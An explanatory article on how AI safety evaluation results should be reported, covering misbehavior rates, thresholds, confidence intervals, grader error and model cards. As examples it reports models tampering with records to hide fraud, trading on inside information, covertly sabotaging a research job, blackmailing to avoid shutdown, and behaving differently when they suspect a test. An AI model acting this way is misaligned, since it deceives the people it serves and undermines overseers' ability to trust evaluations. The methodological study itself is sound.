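# Reporting checklists and evaluation cards for AI safety evaluations

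## Misbehavior rates, red lines and reporting standards

Reporting standards for AI safety evaluations set out what a developer or outside tester should disclose when publishing safety test results. In these tests, researchers put an AI system (usually a large language model with some software around it) into situations where it could do something its makers or users do not want, such as lying to a customer or leaking a file, and measure the percentage of cases in which it does. Changing the wording of the prompt or a single sampling setting can change this percentage by a factor of ten, so a reader who sees only the number learns little. Academic groups, companies and government institutes have written standards to address this, but they disagree about how much a report must contain.

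### The basic terms

A misbehavior rate is the share of test runs in which a system shows a defined unwanted behavior. A run is one attempt at one item, and an item is one test scenario or question. For example, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's research blog, made each model the assistant on the laptop of a fictional startup founder. The founder is closing his company and has secretly paid himself $35,000. The unwanted behavior was tampering with company records in a way that could hide evidence against him. On this one item, with 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered in all 20 (100%), GPT-5.5 in 13 (65%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none (0%).

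A grader, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides which runs count as misbehavior. Here the grader was GPT-5.5, which read each finished transcript and was instructed to count only changes to durable records. A run in which the model sent investors a misleading figure but then left the records alone was counted as having no misbehavior. This choice is defensible because record tampering is the least ambiguous harm in the scenario, but a different choice would have produced different rates from the same transcripts.

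Capability is what a system can do when a tester prompts and equips it well. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Propensity is how likely a system is to behave in a certain way under stated conditions. For example, a model may have the capability to write very persuasively but a low propensity to manipulate people.

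Capability and propensity are hard to separate, because a model that does not do something harmful may simply have been unable to. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the agent two tools that accomplish the same task, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning about the harmful one. The safe tool then returns errors while the scenario adds pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Since both tools take the same skill to use, the agent's choice reflects propensity.

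A red line is a stated limit on behavior or capability that should trigger a consequence, such as halting deployment, if it is crossed. The threshold is the measurable value at which the line counts as crossed. For example, a developer might set a red line by promising not to release an agent that falsifies its users' records. Nobody can check that promise until the developer adds a threshold, such as falsifying records in no more than one run in 100 on a named set of scenarios.

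Two more terms concern the setup. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can act as an agent; a coding assistant that opens files, runs programs and reads the results is a model inside a scaffold. The configuration is the whole collection of settings that the tester used, scaffold included. It breaks down into nine fields:

- the model version, meaning the exact release (in the fraud scenario Claude Opus 4.6 tampered with records in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.7 in 3 and Opus 4.8 in 1);
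- the sampling settings, chiefly temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each next word or word fragment, and top-p, which cuts off the unlikely candidates;
- reasoning effort and token limit, or how much the model may work through before answering and how much text it may produce;
- the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, and the task prompt, which holds the request;
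- the scaffold and tools, down to the tools' names and descriptions;
- whether safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, were on or off;
- the test environment, for instance a simulated company with its files and staff;
- the number of items and of runs per item (one scenario run 20 times is a different test from 20 scenarios run once);
- the grader, with the instructions it follows.

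### One scenario, many rates

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested how much these settings can matter, using a scenario that other researchers had published. A model plays a stock-trading agent with a chance to trade illegally on inside information. A scripted history leads up to a single decision, and the misbehavior rate is the share of runs in which the model makes the illegal trade.

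The first experiment varied only the temperature, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 1.0. Each of the seven models completed 300 runs at each setting. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B always or almost always refused. Mistral Small 3.2 made the trade in between 59% and 76% of runs at each temperature. But DeepSeek V3.1's rate rose from 5.3% at temperature 0 to 53.3% at 0.6 before falling, and Qwen3 235B's rose from 1.7% to about 30%.

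Sampling temperature can determine whether a model passes a threshold. If a developer had promised to hold back any agent that trades illegally in more than 10% of runs, DeepSeek V3.1 would pass at temperature 0 and fail badly at 0.6. The developer could honestly report either result, but a reader who did not know the temperature could not tell which result resembled the behavior of the product on sale.

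Setting the temperature to 0 does not make the test repeatable either. When the researchers repeated batches of 300 runs at a fixed temperature, the rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between batches, and lowering the temperature did not reduce that variation.

Next they held the temperature at 0.7 and changed details that should make no moral difference: the company's name, the AI's name, the stock's ticker symbol, the tool names, the formatting and the phrasing of the messages. They again ran each version 300 times. Llama 3.3 70B's rate ranged from 0% under some company names to 88.7% under other variants. The gap between the highest and lowest rate was 71.3 percentage points for Mistral, 70.7 for DeepSeek and 48.7 for Qwen. Rewording the messages had by far the strongest effect, while changing the ticker symbol or the manager's name had much less.

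The three models that refused did so in all 27,000 of these altered runs. Their refusal may be robust, or their training may have taught them to recognize a well-known published test. The authors admit that the data cannot separate the two explanations, so they wrote three new scenarios and gave them to nine models, most of them newer than the first seven. Rewording alone moved the rate of a given choice by as much as 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. These are worst cases, from the most volatile version of each scenario, and they are not misbehavior rates, because either choice in the new scenarios is defensible. Still, they make it hard to believe that newer models no longer have the problem.

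### Instructions, tools, scaffolds and graders

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much added instructions change a model's behavior. They varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. In one workplace, an AI assistant could quietly fail to send an email it had been asked to send. Some of the largest effects came from lines of text that a tester can add or delete in a minute: giving the model a goal in its system prompt, telling it not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people first.

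The same team found almost no misbehavior in its first versions of the tests and had to modify them until some appeared. Testers call this elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out the behavior or ability that a test is supposed to measure. Elicitation is normal practice, but it makes the resulting rate difficult to interpret, because the rate partly reflects how hard the researchers searched. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to study how the rate changes when one feature changes, and put less weight on the rate itself. Lynch and colleagues warn that they developed their fraud scenario largely against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody looked for a version in which that model misbehaves.

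Even a tool's name can greatly affect a model's score. In *PropensityBench*, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% on the measure of harmful choices when the harmful tool had an alarming name and 59.3% when it had a bland one, though the tool's function and the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six models answering directly with the same models inside three scaffolds, using 60,112 scored answers to questions on bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusal. Two of the scaffolds hardly changed the average. The third, which splits a question into parts and passes them to separate calls of the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, apparently because the multiple-choice options were lost in the splitting. On the flattery questions, that same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8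 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, so no single correction for the scaffold would work for every model.

Gringras also found that the method of measurement often mattered more than the scaffold. Asking the same questions in open-ended form, with a model as grader, shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points compared with multiple choice. When he rechecked five exploratory findings using a simple keyword search to identify refusals, four came out differently, and some of those reversed. These tests used questions and answers rather than agents acting in a simulated office, but there is no obvious reason why agents' transcripts would be easier to grade.

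Token limits can distort a measured misbehavior rate. In one part of the study by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a grader, and the misbehavior was knowingly giving a wrong label. The measured rate was 50.0% with a limit of 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 74.4% with a limit of 32,000, because the lower limit had cut some runs off before the model reached its answer. The clearest figures on reasoning effort come from a capability test, *SWE-Test* (2026), which measures how well models find software vulnerabilities. With feedback, the model GLM-5.1 had a pass rate of 25.0% at low effort and 38.3% at high effort. Without feedback, medium effort did slightly worse than low.

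### When the model suspects a test

Whether the model believes the test environment is real deserves separate treatment. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, a low misbehavior rate is weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Researchers can look for this effect by reading the model's output and sorting runs by whether it mentions being tested. In a second scenario from Lynch and colleagues, where the misbehavior was covert tampering with a research job, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It misbehaved in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The difference is too small to be meaningful with so few runs, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test.

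Other results do support that theory. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment using the blackmail scenario from Anthropic's original 2025 study of agentic misalignment, where some models threatened a user to avoid being shut down. When researchers suppressed the internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to recognizing a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. One team found that reasoning about being tested reduces covert misbehavior, while another found that it has little effect on benchmark answers in models with public weights.

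Testers also can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. A report that counted only unprompted remarks would have shown evaluation awareness falling when it was rising.

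### Four forms of reporting standard

Reporting standards come in four forms. A checklist is a list of items that authors work through before publishing, often noting where in the paper each one is addressed. A card is a short document with fixed headings that accompanies a model or a test; the model card is the best-known example. A data schema fixes the name and type of each field so that software can read the record. For example, "temperature" always appears in the same place and always holds a number. A guidance document, the form government AI institutes tend to publish, explains in prose what good reporting involves and leaves more to the reader's judgment. Some standards combine forms, such as a checklist attached to a longer explanation.

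Other sciences adopted reporting standards before AI safety evaluation did. Medicine has had CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) since 1996. It lists the minimum that any report of a randomized trial should include, and revisions followed in 2001, in 2010 and in the *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025). The current version has a 30-item checklist and a diagram that tracks participants through the trial, according to ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a summary from the European Clinical Research Infrastructure Network. The seven new items include data sharing and conflicts of interest. CONSORT covers the report and not the trial itself, so a report of a badly designed trial can satisfy all 30 items if it describes the trial accurately, but readers will be able to see how the trial was designed.

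## What a reader needs to check a rate against a threshold

A reader can compare a misbehavior rate with a threshold only if both describe the same behavior under the same conditions. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any agent that falsifies records in more than 2% of runs, and then reports a rate of 1.0%. To judge whether the agent meets the threshold, the reader also needs to know whether the 1.0% comes from 100 runs or 10,000, whether the tested agent had the tools it will have on release, and what share of falsified records the grader misses.

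### The check, stated exactly

The misbehavior rate p(c) is the probability that the grader counts a run as showing the unwanted behavior when the system attempts an item from the test set under configuration c. Testers cannot observe p(c) directly, so they estimate it from a count, such as 3 runs graded as misbehavior out of 300.

A threshold rule needs four parts: a limit t; the set C of configurations it covers, such as every setup in which customers can run the product; a way of combining the rates across C; and a required level of confidence, often 95%. The rule can use the worst case, which requires the rate p(c) to be below t for every c in C, or a weighted average, which requires the sum of w(c) × p(c) to be below t, where w(c) is a weight such as the configuration's share of actual use. A threshold check tests whether the data show, with the required confidence, that the combined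 rate is below t.

The word "establish" puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) likewise starts from the assumption that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the data reject that assumption. A developer who runs too few tests therefore fails the check. If the rule presumed the model safe until the data showed otherwise, a developer could pass by testing as little as possible.

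### Five things the report must supply

Each part of this definition is something the reader has to find in the report:

1. The definition of the behavior and its grader (B and J), including how often the grader is wrong.
2. The configuration c, field by field.
3. The number of items, runs and events, separately for each configuration. The reader can't recover any of these from a percentage.
4. The threshold rule, with all four of its parts. The developer should fix it before seeing the results, because anyone who already knows the rates can choose a limit or an average that they satisfy.
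5. The relation between the configurations that the developer tested and the configurations in C.

Even a setting that looks like a technicality, such as temperature, can change the measured rate. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide by a researcher at Anthropic, Miller (2024) warns testers not to lower the temperature just to get steadier results. Suppose the model's first token decides the outcome of a test. If the model picks the harmful option 30% of the time at temperature 1, it will always pick the likelier, harmless one at temperature 0, and the rate on that item falls to zero. An item at 60% rises to 100%. This rounding can move the average in either direction, which may partly explain why DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trades depended so heavily on the temperature.

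The fifth requirement is the easiest to overlook, and more runs cannot make up for failing to meet it. A million runs at temperature 0 would have given a very precise estimate of DeepSeek's rate at that setting, but would not have shown that the rate was about ten times higher at 0.6. The simplest solution is to test the exact configuration that ships. If customers can choose their own settings, the developer could test configurations drawn at random from C, or argue that the tested configurations are harsher than anything customers will use. That argument may be a good one, but readers can judge it only if the developer reports it.

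### Reading, recomputing and rerunning

A reader can check a rate against a threshold at three levels of thoroughness. The easiest is to take the counts from the report, calculate an interval and compare it with the threshold. This takes a few minutes if the report supplies all five things, but the reader has to trust the developer about each of them.

An outsider who has the logs, meaning the transcript, settings and verdict for each run, can recompute the rate to catch arithmetic mistakes. They can also change the definition of what counts toward it. In the startup fraud scenario, they could include the runs in which the model only misled investors and see how much the rate rises. They could also give the transcripts to a second grader, or group the runs by item. But they can't find runs that the developer left out of the logs.

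Rerunning the test can expose that kind of omission and lets the outsider try configurations that the developer didn't. A rerun requires the items, the scaffold and access to the same model version, which the company may have withdrawn by then. The new rate will also differ somewhat from the old one. If a report gives 3 events in 300 runs and a rerun produces 8 in 300, chance alone can easily explain the gap. A rerun therefore needs its own interval and a tolerance that both sides agreed on beforehand.

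### What 300 runs can show

Three events in 300 runs is a rate of 1.0%. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.3% to 2.9%. Over many repetitions of the test, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. This result passes a 3% limit but not the 2% limit from the example above, because a true rate of 2.5% could quite plausibly produce only 3 events.

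These figures come from the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p, where n is the number of runs. The more familiar textbook method calculates this margin using the observed rate in place of p, then adds it to and subtracts it from the observed rate. Here it gives −0.1% to 2.1%. The lower end is impossible and the upper end is too optimistic.

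*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about language models by simulating test results with a known true rate. With 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The method does worst near 0% and 100%, where its interval shrinks to zero width. Miller's guide recommends the textbook method, but for tests with many questions. The Wilson interval is safer for misbehavior, which is usually rare, so even hundreds of runs may produce only a few instances.

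The rule must also specify whether "95%" is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end is a one-sided 97.5% bound. For 3 events in 300 runs, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 2.48%, while the upper end of the two-sided interval is 2.90%. A developer with a limit of 2.5% would therefore pass only if the rule used the one-sided bound.

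### When nothing happens

The true rate can be above zero even when an evaluation reports zero events in n runs. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of approximately 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reading about operations with no recorded complications, for samples of more than 30 patients.

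A tester needs about 300 runs with no events to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. If one event occurs in those 3,000 runs, the tester needs about 4,700 in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no events in 20 runs of the fraud scenario, which by an exact calculation is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

The bound applies to whatever group the tester counted. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups such as an age group, with the subgroup's own number of patients as n. The same applies to configurations. If a developer spreads 3,000 clean runs evenly over ten configurations, each one has only 300 runs and an upper bound of 1%, which is ten times a worst-case limit of 0.1%.

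*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells readers of a "zero events" claim to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Thoroughness can matter as much as sample size. If a grader misses half of all misbehavior, the upper bound on the misbehavior rate after n runs with none detected doubles from 3/n to 6/n, so 3,000 such runs rule out only rates above 0.2%.

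### How pooling can hide a failure

Suppose a developer tests a model 700 times without a scaffold and sees no misbehavior, then tests it 300 times inside a scaffold and sees 18 cases. The pooled rate is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8%, with an interval of about 1.1% to 2.8%, so the model passes a limit of 3%. But the rate inside the scaffold is 18 in 300, or 6%, with an interval of about 3.8% to 9.3%, which is entirely above the limit.

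Every number in the pooled result is correct, but the developer's choice of how many runs to give each configuration determined the outcome. With the same underlying rates, 900 runs outside the scaffold and 100 inside would have given a pooled figure of 0.6%. If the threshold rule calls for an average, the weights should come from how people use the product. If 80% of use takes place inside the scaffold, the average is 4.8% and the model fails. Under a worst-case rule, the model fails regardless of the weights.

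Under a worst-case rule, the reported rate tends to be too high, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. If 20 configurations all have a true rate of 2% and each is run 50 times, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will show 6% or more. A reader who sees only the worst figure could wrongly conclude that the developer has found a dangerous configuration. With separate counts for each configuration, the reader can see that 3 events in 50 runs is weak evidence.

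Testers can measure how much the configuration matters before deciding whether to pool results across configurations. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) splits the variation in agents' scores into differences between configurations and noise between repeated runs of the same configuration. If nearly all the variation is noise, pooling does little harm. But the developer has to show this, which requires running each configuration several times.

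### Repeated runs of the same items

The intervals so far assume that runs are independent, but runs often aren't, because testers run each scenario several times. A model that falsifies records in one run of a scenario is likely to do it again in the next run, so the second run adds less information than a new scenario would.

The within-item correlation measures this effect. It is 0 if two runs of the same item are no more alike than runs of different items, and 1 if every run of an item has the same outcome. Statisticians correct for the same problem in trials that sample groups, such as pupils in one class, by dividing the sample size by a "design effect". *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives it as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the average group size and ICC is the correlation within groups. For 30 items with 10 runs each and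 a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 runs carry as much information as about 55 independent runs (300 / 5.5).

Adding more runs of the same items hardly helps, as this table shows for a correlation of 0.5:

| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 150 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 |
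| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 59 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 2 |

If the 3 events in 300 runs came from 30 items with 10 runs each, the interval of 0.3% to 2.9% is far too narrow. An approximate recalculation with 55 runs instead of 300 gives 0.1% to 8.3%. This range extends well above the 3% limit, so the result that looked like a pass is now largely inconclusive.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents, at least on capability tests. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measured values between 0.304 and 0.774 on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, depending on the model and the difficulty level. On FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents, the values were between about 0.50 and 0.71. The 300 runs would be equivalent to about 80 independent runs at a correlation of 0.304 and about 38 at 0.774. Whether misbehavior tests have similar correlations is an open question.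 A reader can't estimate the correlation from a report of zero events, because every run had the same outcome.

A simple way to avoid the mistake is to average the runs within each item, then treat the items as the sample. *scBench* (2026), a test of how well agents analyze genetic data, does this with 394 items and three runs of each, so its intervals rest on 394 observations, not 1,182. Miller recommends the same procedure, and a correction for items that come in related groups. When he applied that correction to DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error (the usual measure of a result's uncertainty) tripled. The methods are old, and *evalci* (2026), a software library that applies them to language model tests, presents itself as filling a gap in tools, not in theory. But a reader can't use any of these methods on a report that gives only the total number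 of runs.

### These items, or items like them?

How much repeated runs count depends on what the reader wants to know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model performs on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would perform on all similar questions.

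The same distinction applies to misbehavior. A fixed-item rate is the probability of misbehavior on these 30 scenarios, and a generalized rate is the probability across all scenarios of that kind. Both may have the same best estimate, but their intervals differ because only the interval for the generalized rate has to account for the possibility that another 30 scenarios would have produced a different result.

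Suppose 30 events occur in 300 runs, again from 30 items with 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5. For the fixed-item rate, differences between the items are not a source of error, and the 95% interval is approximately 7.6% to 12.4%. For the generalized rate, it is approximately 2% to 18%, more than three times as wide. If the limit is 15%, the model passes on these scenarios, but the results are not enough to tell whether it would pass on similar ones.

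Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and favor a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each item along with the performance of each model. This method often gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging does and shows where the variation comes from, but it requires more assumptions about the data. NIST's online summary of the work, *New Report*, describes two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next but varied more between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, the pattern was reversed. Two tests with the same average can therefore provide different amounts of information about new items. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) has since applied statistical models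 of this type to results from safety benchmarks.

A red line on an agent's behavior normally concerns what the agent will do for its users, whose requests won't be copies of the test items, so the generalized rate is the relevant one. But calculating that rate involves treating the items as a random sample from a larger population, which Miller describes as hypothetical. This assumption is especially questionable for misbehavior tests, because researchers often rewrite their scenarios until some model misbehaves. Thirty scenarios developed this way are not a random sample of office work. Their rate may generalize to other scenarios designed to provoke misbehavior, and the report should say so if that is the intended population.

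### When the grader is wrong

Even a perfect sample gives the wrong rate if the grader makes mistakes. The grader's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real misbehavior that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean runs that it flags. On average, the rate the grader reports will be FPR + (TPR − FPR) × the true rate.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, and a grader catches 90% of misbehavior and wrongly flags 2% of clean runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 contain misbehavior, and the grader flags 9 of them. It also flags about 20 of the 990 clean runs. The reported rate would be about 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the flagged runs would be clean. If the limit is 2%, the model would appear to fail when it should pass.

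When the true rate is low, most runs are clean, so the grader has many chances to raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the true rate at which the bias changes direction. For this grader that is about 17%, and it will overstate any rate below that. A grader that rarely raises false alarms but misses a lot has the opposite effect. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%, a true rate of 3% shows up as 1.9%, and a model that should fail the 2% limit appears to pass.

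A reader who knows the grader's error rates can correct the reported rate by subtracting the FPR and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. In the first example this is (2.88% − 2%) / 88%, which gives back the true 1%. However, testers have to estimate the error rates by having people label some of the transcripts. If people checked 100 clean runs and the grader had flagged 2 of them, the 95% interval for the FPR would go from about 0.6% to 7%. The corrected misbehavior rate would be about 2.6% with an FPR of 0.6%, and zero with an FPR of 7%.

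Feng and colleagues build this uncertainty into the threshold check. They first convert the limit into the rate the grader would report for a model exactly at the limit. For a true limit of 2%, that is 2% + 88% × 2%, or about 3.8%. They then lower that figure to allow for chance in the graded runs and in the estimates of both error rates. With 10,000 graded runs, 50 human-confirmed cases of misbehavior and 100 human-confirmed clean runs, their formula lowers it to about 1.5%. No model could be expected to pass, because this grader would report about 2% even for a model that never misbehaved. With 2,000 confirmed clean runs and the other counts unchanged, the figure is about 3.2%, and the model with a reported rate of 2.9% passes.

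The main illustration in *Noisy but Valid* uses a limit of 25%, where false positives matter much less than they do at 1% or 2%. For a red line that low, the number of clean runs that people have checked may be the most important figure in the report after the event count.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on the new transcripts as on the ones people labeled. It still works if misbehavior becomes more or less common, but not if the grader is worse at recognizing a new model's misbehavior. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the resulting error grows as the gap between TPR and FPR shrinks, and that using one set of labels for several models can distort the comparison between them. A developer who measured the grader's errors on last year's model would need people to label some of the new model's transcripts too.

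## Model cards and research checklists

Under the oldest reporting standards in machine learning, authors answer a short set of general questions, and readers and reviewers judge the answers. The model card, first proposed in 2018, works this way, as do the checklists that research conferences adopted soon afterwards. These standards were developed before most developers steered their models with written prompts, so they don't mention system prompts or scaffolds. Their questions are still broad enough that a careful author could report those settings.

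### Why ask so little

Researchers leave out details when they write up an experiment, and it is hard to get those details from them later. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a check of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data on request, which found that in 93% of cases they did not. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to reproduce 255 machine learning papers, which succeeded for 85% of papers when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who knew their results were solid may have been more willing to help, but the gap is so large that many of the papers probably left out something only their authors knew. The best time to ask for missing details is before publication, when authors still want the reviewers' approval.

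People are also more likely to complete a short form. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, received 6,743 submissions in 2019, and its organizers could hardly have required a long technical record for each. When it introduced its current checklist, NeurIPS (2021) promised to place "minimal burden on authors" and to let them choose how to address each item.

General questions also work in many fields. Kapoor and colleagues wanted a checklist that political scientists and radiologists could both use, so they removed items that apply to only a few kinds of study. They don't require strict adherence to the rest, and let authors and referees decide which items are relevant to a given paper.

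General questions stay useful as the technology changes. The first model cards included a question about which foreseeable factors could change a model's performance, and that is still a good question for someone testing an agent. An expert who listed every important test setting in 2018 might have included the camera lens and the lighting, because image recognition was a central concern, but would have had no reason to include the names of an agent's tools.

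The approach can fail because it relies on authors to know which settings matter and on reviewers to notice what is missing. The earlier experiments with the illegal-trading scenario showed that the settings that matter can be surprising.

### The nine sections of a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) responded to evidence that commercial face recognition systems made disproportionately many errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women. Buyers could learn very little about this from the systems' documentation. The paper proposed that anyone releasing a model should publish a one- or two-page card with it, and included two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that scores how toxic a written comment is.

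The table lists the nine sections, what the smile detector's card contained in each, and what a tester could write there for a misbehavior test such as the startup fraud scenario.

| Section | Smile detector | Test for falsifying records |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developers, date, version, type of network | Exact model release |
| Intended use | Entertainment and aids for blind people; not for detecting emotions | What the agent will do for customers |
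| Factors | Age and gender | Temperature, prompts, scaffold, token limit |
| Metrics | Four error rates, with 95% intervals | Misbehavior rate with its interval; the grader's error rates |
| Evaluation data | Test portion of a public set of celebrity photographs | The items, and the number of runs of each |
| Training data | Training portion of the same set | Whether the model had seen published versions of the items |
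| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by age, by gender and by both | Rate for each configuration |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures | Who would be harmed if the agent did this at work |
| Caveats and recommendations | No results by race or skin type | Setups that nobody tested |

The last column shows that the format can hold most of what a threshold check needs, but Mitchell and colleagues had simpler systems in mind. Their two examples are classifiers, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments, and neither uses a system prompt or tools.

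"Metrics" therefore meant the ways a classifier can be wrong. Besides the false positive rate, the smile detector's card gives the false negative rate (the share of smiles it misses), the false discovery rate (the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong), and the false omission rate (the share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong). The grader is the part of a misbehavior test that most resembles this detector, since it also sorts cases into two groups. A tester could publish a model card for the grader with few changes to the format, and readers could use it to correct the reported rate of misbehavior for the grader's mistakes.

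The "decision threshold" on a model card is the score above which the classifier answers yes, which is also different from the threshold of a red line. The smile detector's was 0.5. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone running a surveillance system may care most about missed faces, while the people under surveillance care about false alarms. They wanted authors to explain their choice of threshold, and ideally to publish the card with a slider so that readers could try other values.

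### Variation across groups

The main innovation of model cards was to break results down by group. The smile detector's false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, which the overall rate would not have shown. The toxicity card shows that the first version of the program performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A later version did much better, and Mitchell and colleagues cite this improvement to argue that developers should update the card with every release.

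"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also asks for results for combinations of groups, and cites a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating against Black women, because it hired many women and many Black people. But it hired white women as secretaries and Black men for its factories, so counting women and Black people separately did not show how it treated Black women.

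Averaging results across configurations can also hide a high failure rate. Suppose a tester tries a model at two temperatures, with and without tools, using the same number of runs for each of the four combinations. The model falsifies records in 13% of runs at the high temperature with tools, and in 1% of runs for each of the other three combinations. A table by temperature would show 1% and 7%, and so would a table by tool access. Every figure in both tables would be under a limit of 10%, although the model exceeds that limit at the high temperature with tools.

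Mitchell and colleagues' "factors" section covers groups of people, instruments such as the type of camera, and environmental conditions such as lighting and humidity. They ask authors to state which factors are likely to matter, which ones they tested, and why the two lists differ. A tester who listed temperature as likely to matter would have to explain testing at only one temperature, but the format does not require anyone to consider temperature in the first place. Mitchell and colleagues also describe their sections as suggestions that authors can adapt, and say that companies need not reveal private information or proprietary training techniques.

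### From model cards to system cards

Model cards became common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,000 of them and found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. This gives developers an incentive to write one, though a download does not show that anyone read the card or that it was accurate. The same study lists web applications for writing cards, lessons about them from Code.org and Kaggle, and a guide to reporting a model's carbon emissions. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors still lists the original model card proposal among its recommended templates.

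Companies that build large language models have since expanded the format into the system card, which covers the model together with the safeguards around it. It usually reports safety tests, including tests for deception and other misbehavior. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023. System cards can run to more than a hundred pages, so they have room for far more detail than Mitchell and colleagues expected. However, each company chooses its own headings and how much to disclose about each test. A system card may describe one scenario's prompts, tools and grader at length, then give only a percentage for the next, so even a long card may not let a reader check a particular rate.

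### REFORMS: 32 items for scientific studies

Mitchell and colleagues wrote for people who release models, while Kapoor and colleagues address researchers who use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as a claim about how well anyone can predict children's life outcomes.

Their main worry was data leakage, in which information that a model should not have during a test gets into its training or inputs and makes it look better than it is. One company's program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Doctors typically prescribe antibiotics after they diagnose sepsis, so the program was partly predicting something doctors already knew. Two members of the REFORMS group had earlier found leakage affecting hundreds of papers in 17 fields. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*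 argues that existing checklists and model cards did not address the problem.

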